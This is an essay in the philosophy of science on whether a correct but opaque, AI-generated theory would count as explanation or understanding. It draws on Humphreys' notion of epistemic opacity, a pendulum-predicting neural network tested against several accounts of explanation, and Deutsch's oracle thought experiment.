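# Correct but opaque: whether an AI-generated scientific theory that nobody can explain would count as understanding

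## What it means for a theory to be correct but opaque

A scientific theory is correct but opaque when its predictions come true but people cannot follow its content, or cannot follow why it is right. Philosophers of science came to the subject through computer simulation, and artificial intelligence has since made it a practical concern. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected fifty research problems that had never appeared online, each about a day's work for a top physicist. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. Calculations with a definite answer are some way from a new theory of nature, and AI had made no major discovery in physics by the end of November 2026, according to *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (果壳, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the same interviews.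 Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, one of the physicists interviewed, expects AI to write whole papers alone by the summer of 2027, and thinks that a year later people will no longer be able to tell what it is doing.

Suppose a machine produces a theory that passes every test, but nobody can say why it is right. Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, asks whether physics is entering an era of "discoveries without understanding". The computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot compares this to chess, where grandmasters trust an engine's move because the engine wins, though they often cannot say what the move is for. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that such a science would remain a powerful tool for solving problems, but people might no longer be able to explain why the world is as it is.

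### Four questions

Discussions of such a theory tend to run together four questions that can have different answers:

- Is the theory correct?
- Does it explain anything?
- Does anyone understand nature by means of it?
- Are scientists satisfied with it?

A prediction states what will happen or what a measurement will show, while an explanation says why it happens. A tide table gives the times of high water for a year ahead, which may be all a sailor needs, but it does not explain why most coasts have two high waters a day. A person understands something when they grasp why or how it happens and can use that grasp on new cases. Philosophers disagree about what a good explanation must contain and about what this grasp requires.

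A simulation may be correct and still leave its users without understanding. *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) reports an example from Anne L'Huillier, who shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on extremely short pulses of light, at a meeting of laureates in Lindau. Early in her field, atoms in intense laser light gave off bursts at much higher frequencies than anyone had expected. Simulations eventually reproduced the effect, but L'Huillier thinks physicists still did not understand it. Understanding, for her, is "an intuition and an image", and they had neither until someone built a simplified model that let them picture the process. William Phillips, a laureate on the same panel, pointed to his tie, which had a pattern of electrons circling a nucleus like planets. Physicists know that this picture of the atom is wrong, but they keep it because it helps them think. A false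 picture may therefore help physicists in ways that a correct simulation cannot.

Whether anyone understands a theory depends partly on whether "anyone" includes machines. Heiner Linke, who moderated the panel, asked whether humans or a model must understand something for it to count as understood. The philosopher Freeborn (2026) holds in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that an agent understands a property of a system when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the system, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions but generally fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because they unify phenomena only weakly. On this account, a machine could understand a phenomenon that no person understands, though that would not help people understand it.

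Whether a theory satisfies scientists depends on what they want from it, and they want different things. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine a device that correctly predicts every experiment in particle physics, and write that scientists "would not be satisfied with the oracle alone". David Sutherland, a theorist at Glasgow, told Malone that he ranks the reproducibility of a result above the interpretability of the model behind it. The theorist Juan Maldacena does not mind who creates the knowledge as long as humans can still understand it, 果壳 reports. Daniel Harlow of MIT would refuse a solution to quantum gravity if it meant the end of physics done by people, and doubts that he would even look at the result. A scientist's satisfaction with a theory may therefore be a poor guide to how much the theory explains.

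### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the usual term for what is missing. Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, a book on computational methods in science, wrote of processes that are "epistemically opaque". Four years later he split the notion into a weaker and a stronger form. The definitions in Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, run as follows:

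- A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if it has epistemically relevant elements that X does not know at t.
- It is essentially opaque to X if X, being the kind of creature X is, could never know them all.

Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, they are the steps that justify the theorem, though one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Opacity in the weaker sense therefore depends on the person and the time. A proof may be opaque to a student in October and clear to the same student in June. Study cannot remove essential opacity, because it does not change the kind of mind X has.

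Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. He distinguishes this from the situation in a large research team, where no member understands the whole but the members divide the work among themselves. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. By that standard, a theory that a team could work through in ten years is opaque to an engineer who must rely on it next week.

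Essential opacity is a relation between one process and one kind of mind, so a mind that cannot follow the process may still be able to understand the result another way. Two critics of Humphreys, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, pointed out that mathematicians might one day invent functions that solve the equations now left to simulation. Humphreys accepted that the opacity between the model and its application would then disappear. People would still be unable to survey the billions of steps in the old simulation, but physicists would no longer need them. Similarly, a machine's theory that seems impossible to understand in its first form might be understood in another.

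In a March 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, Schwartz suggested the bleaker possibility that humans are simply incapable of understanding a theory of everything, as cats will never understand chess (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). A cat lacks the concepts that chess requires, so a shorter explanation would not help it. If people similarly lacked the concepts for a theory, its opacity would be permanent. But this is only an analogy. Unlike cats, people write things down and have acquired new concepts over generations, and nobody has a theory of everything with which to test the claim.

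### Where the opacity lies

Opacity can lie in the system that found a theory, the derivation that supports it, or the theory's content, and these three kinds of opacity have very different consequences.

GPT-6 Astra, the model in Raju's test, is an example of an opaque discoverer. Nobody can trace how its billions of operations led to a given answer, but physicists could check the answers without looking inside the network. At first the model seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. Raju and his colleagues then gave it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. It identified subtle errors in the human solutions, and its score rose to 49 after the physicists rechecked them.

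Scientists do not submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers, as Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) remark in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, and an artificial theorist need not disclose its internal encoding either. Nobody knows which events in Einstein's brain led him to general relativity, and physicists do not think less of the theory for that. A reader who shares the author's concepts can work from a published account of which quantities the theory relates, how it relates them, and which measurements would count against it.

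This holds only if people can test the theory independently of the system that produced it. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, told the Lindau panel that trust requires knowing which data went into training and which the developers held back. Without that knowledge, a successful prediction may just reproduce an answer from the training data. The comparison with human authors also fails for a network that only produces predictions, because there is no separate theory to read. The trained network is the nearest thing to a theory, and its content is itself opaque.

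In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a result with an opaque derivation. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, allow a fluid to reach infinite speed. Anyone with some physics can grasp that conclusion. The proof is correct, but Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...*, reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Mathematicians in this position can build on the result, but they do not know why it is true, so they learn little that would help with the next problem.

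The hard case is a theory whose content is opaque. Jeannot distinguishes this from the familiar complaint about uninterpretable models. He thinks the greater risk is that the theories and conceptual frameworks AI systems generate may themselves be inaccessible, so that scientists could not argue about them, extend them, or know when they fail. Even a short theory can have this defect. Kaiser and colleagues give the formula x = y · z, which is not a scientific theory until someone says what the letters stand for. Any new concept also has to connect with old ones. A reader who meets the invented word "barbarbar" can do nothing with it until told, say, that it is a mammal. Suppose a machine computes y and z from detector readings by a recipe of many thousand steps, and x comes out right every time. Physicists would then have a short, correct formula without knowing what it describes.

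Particle physics offers some evidence that this could happen. Boge and de Regt's *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* discusses an experiment by Chang and colleagues on a neural network that sorted simulated collisions into traces of a hypothetical new particle and ordinary background. The experimenters reweighted the data to flatten the distribution of one quantity, the invariant mass, so that it carried no information. The network, which had been very successful, then began to fail. It had evidently relied on the mass, although nobody had given it that concept.

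Chang and colleagues could discover this because physicists already had the concept and knew which quantity to flatten. If the network had relied on a quantity that physics has no name for, nobody would have known what to flatten. Boge and de Regt also cite a finding by Ilyas and colleagues that image classifiers can exploit features that people do not notice and that a little noise destroys. These features still work on new images. The experiments make it plausible that a successful system could depend on quantities its users cannot name, although none of these systems is an opaque theory, and a classifier does much less than a theory of matter. Boge also holds that networks may only emulate having concepts, which he thinks makes the difficulty worse.

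### Two senses of "correct"

Calling a theory correct may mean that it predicts well, or that it accurately describes what exists and how it works. The definition of an opaque theory requires only that it predict well. Jeannot uses "true" in the same sense when he grants that a theory nobody comprehends could be true "in a narrow empirical sense".

A program can compute a factorial, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, by multiplying in a loop or by using a recursive procedure that calls itself to get the factorial of the next smaller number. Kaiser and colleagues use this example to show that such details do not matter to someone who only needs the value. They would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know how the program works, and even a long, accurate list of outputs would not reveal which method it uses. Similarly, a theory that reproduces every measurement may do so through a different process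 from the one in nature.

Mathematical consistency is a weaker standard than either sense of "correct". Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics in Canada, says in Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. We can find out whether it does only through observation and experiment, and the answer is provisional because every prediction assumes that what held in past tests will hold in the next.

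Opacity is no great obstacle to checking whether a theory predicts correctly. Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at Basel, told Malone that people could verify an AI's physics by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions, and at least the testing requires no insight into the theory. Checking whether an opaque theory is true is harder. Physicists can examine a readable theory's assumptions one at a time, compare them with what other theories imply, and look for the objects the theory posits. If the theory's content is opaque, they have only its record of predictions and cannot even state what the world would have to be like for it to be true.

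Whether accurate predictions are enough depends on what one wants from science. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that science aims to get the observable phenomena right, which a theory can do without a true account of what lies behind them. A philosopher who thinks that only a true account of causes or laws can explain will doubt that perfect predictions alone explain anything.

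## Whether an opaque theory can explain anything

A simple pendulum is a small weight, the bob, hanging on a light string. If the swings are small, the time T it takes to swing over and back depends only on the length L of the string and the strength of gravity g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

On Earth, where g is about 9.81 metres per second squared, a pendulum one metre long takes 2.01 seconds to swing back and forth, and one four metres long takes 4.01 seconds. Suppose a neural network has learned from measurements of real pendulums to predict both times correctly, along with the time for every other length anyone has tried. It has a million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can find anything about pendulums in them.

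Whether this network explains why the longer pendulum takes 4.01 seconds depends on what an explanation is. Philosophers have developed six main accounts since 1948. The pendulum is a useful test for these accounts because physicists already have a good explanation to compare the network with.

### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with the circumstances. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, for example, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside. Then the mercury warms, and it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the laws of thermal expansion and the construction of the thermometer could have deduced both the drop and the rise. An explanation of this kind has to meet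 four conditions:

- The statement of what happened follows logically from the explanation.
- The explanation contains general laws, and the deduction would fail without them.
- Experiment or observation could test the explanation.
- The statements in the explanation are true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). It covers laws as well as events, because a physicist can explain a law by deducing it from a more general one. The pendulum formula, for example, follows from Newton's mechanics in a few lines. When the string makes a small angle θ with the vertical, gravity pulls a bob of mass m back along its arc with a force of about mgθ. Newton's second law sets this force equal to mass times acceleration. The mass cancels, leaving Lθ″ = −gθ, where θ″ is the angular acceleration, and the solution repeats every 2π√(L/g) seconds.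 The deduction shows why a heavier bob swings no faster, and why a pendulum must be four times as long to take twice the time.

The network's output, "4.01", is not itself a deduction. But the trained network computes a fixed function, N, and someone could write out the general statement that every simple pendulum of length L has the period N(L). At 500 parameters to the page, the statement would fill 2,000 pages. Together with the length of four metres, it entails a period of 4.01 seconds, which anyone with a stopwatch can test. The statement may be false for lengths far outside the training data, but the textbook formula is not strictly true either, since a pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18% longer than the formula predicts.

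The network's status therefore depends on whether the statement about N is a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the accidental generalization that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. He never found a general test to tell the two apart, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, no later proposal has won general acceptance. Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network's configuration can serve as the law-like part of a deduction, with the input as the circumstances. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network instantiates a law at all. Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, their deduction explains why the machine printed 4.01, not why the pendulum behaves as it does.

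None of the four conditions concerns length or legibility. If the statement about N is a law, its 2,000 pages explain the period just as the formula does, even if no one can follow them. Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that explanation and prediction had the same logical form. Both deduce an event from laws and circumstances, but we explain an event when we already know it has occurred and predict it when we deduce it beforehand. On this view, an opaque theory that predicts events by deducing them from true laws needs nothing more to explain them.

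### The flagpole and its shadow

Some deductions from laws explain nothing, which is a problem for this model. The standard example goes back to Sylvain Bromberger, and the numbers here come from van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. But we can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length in the same way, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

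The deduction can also contain irrelevant facts. In Wesley Salmon's example, John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills this year, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant. We can deduce that Jones has not become pregnant, but the pills are irrelevant. In other cases we have an explanation but no deduction. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection, although nobody could have deduced from the infection that paresis would follow, or even that it was likely. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon called it untenable to restrict explanation to deduction when physics strongly suggests that the universe is not deterministic.

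The pendulum raises the same problem as the flagpole. From a period of 4.01 seconds, we can use the formula to calculate a length of four metres. Hempel discussed this case in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), using a pendulum of 100 centimetres with a period of two seconds. He agreed that people more readily accept the length as explaining the period than the reverse, perhaps because we can change the length at will and so control the period. But he did not find this reason persuasive, because we can also change the period at will by changing the length, and neither can change without the other as long as the pendulum stays in one place.

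A second network, trained to compute lengths from periods, would be just as accurate as the first. If either network explains anything, we cannot determine by deduction alone which one does.

### Causes and interventions

Most philosophers who wanted to say that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, turned to causes. Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* judges Salmon's *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984) the most interesting general treatment of explanation since Hempel's. For Salmon, we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that produced it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a rolling ball carries a scratch. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a bump in the wall distorts it only while it crosses the bump. Sunlight travels past the pole to the ground, but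 no causal process runs from the shadow back to the pole.

To explain the period in this way, a physicist would describe how gravity pulls the bob down and the string holds it to its arc. The network contains no such description. Its weights are, in a phrase Schuster and Boge quote from Boge, "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content". By this standard the formula alone explains little more than the network does, since it mentions neither the string's tension nor the bob's motion. The explanation comes from the mechanics used to derive the formula.

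Salmon's account has trouble identifying which properties are relevant. The bob carries both its colour and its speed along with it, and we cannot tell which one matters by tracing the process. The account also has trouble where physicists know of no process to trace. Van Fraassen gives the example of two photons from one atom whose behaviour at two distant filters is correlated, although quantum theory supplies no causal mechanism for the correlation.

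James Woodward's own account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), defines relevance in terms of interventions. An intervention changes one quantity in a way that can affect a second only through the first. If some intervention on the first would change the second, the first is a cause of the second. An explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under such interventions. Sawing ten feet off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole's height unchanged.

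This also answers Hempel, who considered a pendulum at only one location. On the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², a one-metre pendulum has a period of 4.94 seconds, but it is still one metre long. The period can change without the length changing, so the length does not depend on the period.

The network does surprisingly well here. If someone lengthens the string from one metre to four, it gives the right new period, which is the kind of information Woodward asks for. But it could have learned the wrong dependence. Suppose it also received the weight of the bob, and all the long pendulums in its training data had heavy bobs. It might then predict long periods for heavy bobs, and it would fail for a heavy bob on a short string. Experimenters could discover this by varying one quantity at a time, without examining the network's parameters.

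A network that takes only the pendulum's length as input would still return 2.01 seconds on the Moon. The formula gets the right answer there because it includes g. On Woodward's account, the network explains something, but the formula explains more because it covers more changes. Engineers could close much of that gap by training the network on pendulums in different gravity, but this would not make the network easier to interpret.

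In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens builds an explanation by starting with a full causal account of an event, removing whatever isn't needed to deduce the event, and making what remains as abstract as possible. An explanation of a pendulum's period would omit the bob's colour and mass and the faint pull of Mars, but keep the length of the string and the strength of gravity. Strevens removes details because they made no difference to the outcome, not merely to make the explanation easier for the reader.

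The network fails this test both because its parameters do not describe causes of the swing and because a small change to almost any one of them would leave the answer at 4.01. But abstraction needs a limit, because a statement that the pendulum had either its actual causes or some quite unrelated set is more abstract than a statement of the actual causes alone, and it may still entail the period. Strevens therefore also requires the causes in an explanation to form a cohesive whole, though this requirement is hard to state exactly.

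Causal accounts of explanation also work only if there are causes to find. Strevens, whom Jansson (2015) quotes in *Explanatory Asymmetries*, tries to accommodate nearly every theory of causation, but he has to reject the view that fundamental physics contains no causal relations, because on that view he cannot solve the flagpole problem. Jansson adds that philosophers who accept some non-causal explanations can still say that the shadow does not causally explain the pole, but they cannot conclude from this that it does not explain the pole at all.

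Jansson's own solution relies on the conditions under which a law applies. At night the pole has no shadow but keeps its height, and we can observe this without any theory of causes. Likewise, a pendulum in a freely falling lift has no period but keeps its length. Physicists who use the formula know that it does not apply in the lift. The network would still return 2.01 seconds there, and a user could not tell from that number that it no longer makes sense to ask for the period.

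### Unification

Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that we have to accept without explanation. He thought that the search for a special link between one fact and another had missed this main point. One of his examples is the theory that a gas consists of molecules obeying the laws of mechanics. If physicists could deduce from it only how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas vary together, they would merely have exchanged one brute fact for another. But they can also deduce how fast gases diffuse and how much heat they absorb, and the same mechanics applies to planets and falling bodies.

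To make this exact, he needs a way to count laws. Let K be the set of laws that scientists accept, along with the laws that follow from them. Two laws are independently acceptable if there could be enough evidence for one without there being enough for the other. A law is atomic if nobody can split it into parts that are acceptable independently of the whole. The size of a set of laws, K-card, is the smallest number of atomic laws equivalent to it. If con(S) is the set of independently acceptable consequences of a law S, then S explains the laws in that set when

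K-card(con(S) ∪ {S}) < K-card(con(S))

Newton's laws pass the test because they replace the pendulum formula, Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies with a smaller number of laws. Joining the older laws with "and" doesn't reduce their number, because the combined statement can be split into the same laws again. The network also fails the test, because it doesn't connect pendulums with anything else in physics.

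It is hard to say how many laws a theory contains. We could split the pendulum formula into one law for strings shorter than two metres and another for longer ones, and measurements might support either law alone. Taken literally, Friedman's definition would then count the formula as two laws, or as many more if we split it further. He admits that he has nothing very illuminating to say about when one law is acceptable independently of another. Until someone supplies a rule, there is no settled answer to whether a million fitted parameters amount to one law or a million.

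Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A physicist working on a pendulum, a planet or a falling stone follows the same pattern of identifying the forces, inserting them into Newton's second law and solving for the motion. For Kitcher, the best system of explanations yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided that each pattern strictly limits what can fill its blanks. Without that limit, "God wanted it, and whatever God wants happens" would explain everything. Kitcher also had an answer to the flagpole problem. We already explain the sizes of objects by how they were made and what has happened to them since, and this works even for poles that cast no shadow. Deducing heights from shadows would therefore add a pattern without adding any conclusions.

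On this account, a neural network has a problem whether or not we fix its weights. If we treat the weights as blanks to fill in, the same pattern of multiplying and adding will fit almost any data, so it is far too loose. If we fix them, the pattern is strict but covers only pendulums. A single network with fixed weights that also handled planets, tides and falling stones would be a much stronger candidate, even if nobody could read it. Friedman, at least, allowed the basic phenomena to be "as strange, unfamiliar, and unnatural as you wish" if their total number fell.

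Unification, however, has its own version of the flagpole problem. Newton's mechanics lets an astronomer deduce where Mars was last year from where it is today, using the same pattern of argument as a forecast. This deduction is as unifying as any other, but Mars's position today does not explain its position last year.

### The question someone is asking

All these accounts try to say what explains what, whoever is asking. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words of the question do not fix what it asks. He represents a question by three components:

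Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact in question. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he did not eat a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may want to know why he did not refuse it, which calls for a motive. An answer says that P and some relevant fact A are true and that the alternatives are false. A good answer is probable given what the people in the conversation already accept, favours P over the alternatives, and compares well with other answers.

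Van Fraassen illustrates this with a story about a tower and its shadow. A French nobleman tells his guest that he built the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A housemaid says that he had murdered his lover, and that he made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. If she is right, the length of the shadow he wanted explains the height of the tower. Similarly, a clockmaker can explain that the pendulum is 99.4 centimetres long because it had to swing back and forth in two seconds.

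For van Fraassen, one fact explains another relative to a theory, and the theory need not be true. Suppose people accept the network's function N as their theory of pendulums. A visitor asks why the pendulum in the hall takes 4.01 seconds when the one on the shelf takes 2.01. "Because it is four metres long" is a good answer, and N supports it. But if a physicist asks how gravity produces the swing, N provides no answer. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the network explains the period only because they have different questions in mind.

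Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation, so the position of the planets at a man's birth can explain the date of his death if people count it as relevant. Van Fraassen can reply that people evaluate answers against accepted science, which gives astrology no support. But he is less confident in his theory of evaluation than in the rest of his account, and he does not think it complete. He also regards explanatory power as a reason to use a theory, not an extra reason to believe it. An opaque theory that answered none of our questions could still fit the observations best.

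### Explanations that nobody grasps

The six accounts divide over the network, and they also divide over whether people have any part in making something an explanation.

| Account | Does the network explain the period? | Do people come into it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from laws | Yes, if the statement about N is a true law | No |
| Unification | No, if it covers only pendulums | Only through the laws or arguments that scientists accept |
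| Causal processes | No, it describes none | No |
| Interventions | In part, for changes of length | They must be able to obtain the information |
| Difference-making causes | No, its parameters do not describe causes | No |
| Answers to questions | For some questions | Yes, they supply the question and the background |

If explanation does not depend on people, an explanation can exist that nobody grasps. Suppose someone wrote down the causes of the pendulum's motion in a code that nobody could break. On Salmon's account, the document would still describe what explains the period. The network fails to explain the period because it contains no such description, so decoding it would not help.

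Hempel had deliberately left people out of his account of explanation. He and Oppenheim warned against confusing theoretical understanding with a feeling of familiarity. A falling stone is more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains it. Familiarity can also mislead, as in Edgar Zilsel's example, which they cite, of a town under heavy bombing. If the townspeople's morale collapses, we feel that we understand why, but we would feel the same if they became defiant. In 1965 Hempel added that whether an account makes something intelligible depends on who hears it. A beginner may accept a proof that a mathematician would reject, and be baffled by a sound one. Logicians therefore define proof without mentioning readers, and Hempel wanted to define explanation the same way.

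Friedman replied that Hempel had confused two meanings of "pragmatic". Understanding is psychological because it concerns people's thoughts, but that does not mean it varies from person to person. Whether it is rational to believe something on given evidence also concerns people's thoughts, but the answer is the same for everyone. Understanding might be objective in that way, and if so, a theory of explanation should include an account of how explanations produce it. Hempel suggested that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. Friedman objected that a falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm without helping us understand why storms occur. The network gives us equally good reason to expect 4.01 seconds, but by Friedman's argument that is not enough for understanding.

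Friedman's reply is convincing, but his definition does not guarantee what he asks for. It counts laws and deductions but does not require that any person be able to carry out the deductions. A machine might reduce all of physics to one law whose consequences only machines could derive. By Friedman's definition, the machine would have explained a great deal, even though people would understand no more than before.

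According to Hempel, someone who says that a lighted cigarette set fire to a haystack implies that some law connects the two, even if no one can state it. He compares such a claim to "a note saying that there is a treasure hidden somewhere". Woodward calls this the hidden structure strategy, and objects that people cannot get the understanding they already have from a law they do not know. If he is right, whatever is hidden in an opaque theory explains nothing to its users until they learn what it is.

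*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) builds on logical systems that treat explanation as a fact about the world, which a person may or may not know. Wei's system instead gives each person their own set of available explanations. It also grades understanding, so a child and an astronomer can both understand why the Earth orbits the Sun, but the astronomer understands it better. In the older systems, an opaque theory could contain an explanation that nobody knows, whereas Wei's system requires an explanation to be available to a particular person.

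Both sides can accept Strevens's slogan, quoted by Wei, "No understanding without explanation". They can also agree that people who cannot follow a theory do not understand the world through it. They disagree about whether an opaque theory can explain anything, and this affects what scientists should do next. If the theory already contains an explanation, scientists should try to decode it. But a network that has only fitted a curve to the periods of pendulums may contain no explanation to decode, and then scientists will have to work out the mechanics themselves.

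## An oracle that predicts every experiment

In this debate, an oracle is an imagined device that correctly predicts the result of every experiment but gives no reasons. The pendulum network dealt with one kind of object, and an engineer could always wonder whether it would fail on the next one. The oracle is never wrong, so anything its users lack must be something other than accuracy.

### Deutsch's device

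In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1997) imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist visits the Earth and leaves behind an oracle that can predict the result of every experiment. He uses the story to argue against instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only an instrument for making predictions. He quotes Steven Weinberg, who wrote that once we can predict the images on astronomers' photographic plates, "it simply doesn't matter" whether we ascribe them to gravitational fields or to curved space and time. Deutsch argues that if instrumentalists were right, people who had the oracle would need scientific theories only for entertainment.

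Deutsch then points out that the oracle could predict how a spaceship would perform on a test flight, but someone would have to design the ship first. If the oracle predicted that the ship would explode on takeoff, the engineers would still have to work out how to prevent the explosion, and to do that they would need to know how the ship was supposed to work. Similarly, a physicist could ask how a test of a new theory would turn out, but only after someone had thought of the theory and the test. The oracle would therefore replace laboratories and particle accelerators but not theories.

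The physical world, Deutsch adds, is already such an oracle. Anyone who carries out an experiment gets its result, but no explanation. Consulting the extraterrestrial's oracle would be another way of doing an experiment. It would be more convenient for some purposes and less for others, because users would have to describe each experiment in a standard language, and some descriptions would be too complex to type in.

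Describing the experiment also takes some theory. Deutsch (2016) argues that any testable theory must explain which variables would confound a test and which would not, so "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist". Someone who asks the oracle about a pendulum has to decide whether to mention the air pressure, the colour of the bob and the phase of the Moon. A user with no idea what matters would have to mention everything, or risk omitting a relevant detail and getting a prediction that doesn't apply to their pendulum.

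### The instrumentalist's reply

Instrumentalists can accept most of this. Deutsch has shown that explanations help people design spaceships and think of tests, but instrumentalists never had to deny that explanations are useful. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa describes their position in a review of Henk de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On a fairly standard empiricist view, explanations contribute to knowledge only by helping scientists fit the observable facts, and any further value they have is practical or psychological. Deutsch complains in Times Higher Education's *A new fabric of reality?* that this view makes explanations "optional extras". The spaceship example shows that explanations are more than optional in practice, but it does not show that science should seek them for their own sake.

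An instrumentalist can also reply that engineers could search for a design instead of thinking of one. A computer could generate spaceships, submit each to the oracle and keep the one that flies. It could not try every design, because a design with a hundred yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ versions, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. But it could make a small change to the best design so far, keep the change if the oracle predicted a better flight, and repeat. Natural selection produced wings in much this way, without anyone understanding aerodynamics. Deutsch's claim that we could not even begin to improve a design without understanding it is therefore too strong, though people would still have to decide what counts as a better flight and which parts the computer may vary.

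Some scientists already use AI systems as an instrumentalist would. Kaiser and colleagues call this the "oracular" perspective, in which researchers value accurate predictions and don't try to find out how the system links its inputs to its outputs. They consider it a good way to find facts hidden in large data sets. But such a system finds associations, which may depend on quirks of the data. A perfect oracle would not have this problem, so the thought experiment presents the instrumentalist's case in its strongest form.

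Even then, accurate prediction may not be all we want from a theory. In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) question why an acceptable theory must get the facts right, and say that a good theory can also help us understand the world and help us manage it. The spaceship is a problem of management. Deutsch says that theoretical physicists want understanding, and clever searching, however extensive, would not give them that.

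### Moving molecules

De Regt and Dennis Dieks, two Dutch philosophers of physics, imagined an oracle in 2005 to ask what such physicists want. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) quotes their answer that scientists would want to "grasp how the predictions are generated" and to get a sense of what to expect in particular cases. Krenn and colleagues' oracle also predicts the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein, and Krenn and Champion retold this version in 2026. They agree that the device would revolutionize science and technology, but say scientists would still want to know where its predictions came from.

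This wish could be to understand the device or to understand nature. Suppose the extraterrestrials had performed every possible experiment, and the oracle just looks up the results. Users who opened the box would then learn how the device makes its predictions, but they would understand nature no better. A chemist trying to understand a reaction wants to know why the substances behave as they do. Looking inside the oracle would help with that only if its workings corresponded to something in the reaction.

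De Regt went on to develop a theory of what scientific understanding requires. He sets aside the feeling of understanding as unreliable and looks at what scientists can do. The theory has two criteria, which de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, give in the form they took in his 2017 book:

- **Understanding a phenomenon.** Scientists understand a phenomenon P exactly when there is an explanation of P that rests on an intelligible theory T, fits the observations and is free of contradiction.
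- **Intelligibility.** A theory T, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in a context C if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations.

*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima, 2025) summarizes an example that De Regt takes from Ludwig Boltzmann, one of the founders of the molecular theory of gases. Suppose someone heats a sealed can of air. If air consists of molecules flying about, heating it makes them fly faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who pictures the moving molecules can see this without calculating, and can also see that squeezing the air into a smaller can will raise the pressure, because the molecules have less far to travel between hits.

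The calculation shows by how much. A molecule of mass m that flies back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart gives one of the walls a momentum of 2mv at each hit, and returns every 2L/v seconds. The average force on the wall is therefore

2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L

The pressure depends on the square of the speed because a faster molecule hits both harder and more often. Temperature in kelvin is proportional to the average of mv², so heating the can from 20°C to 80°C (293 to 353 kelvin) raises the pressure by 20%. The oracle would also predict 20%. But a physicist can tell before calculating that the pressure must go up, and would notice at once if a calculation showed it going down.

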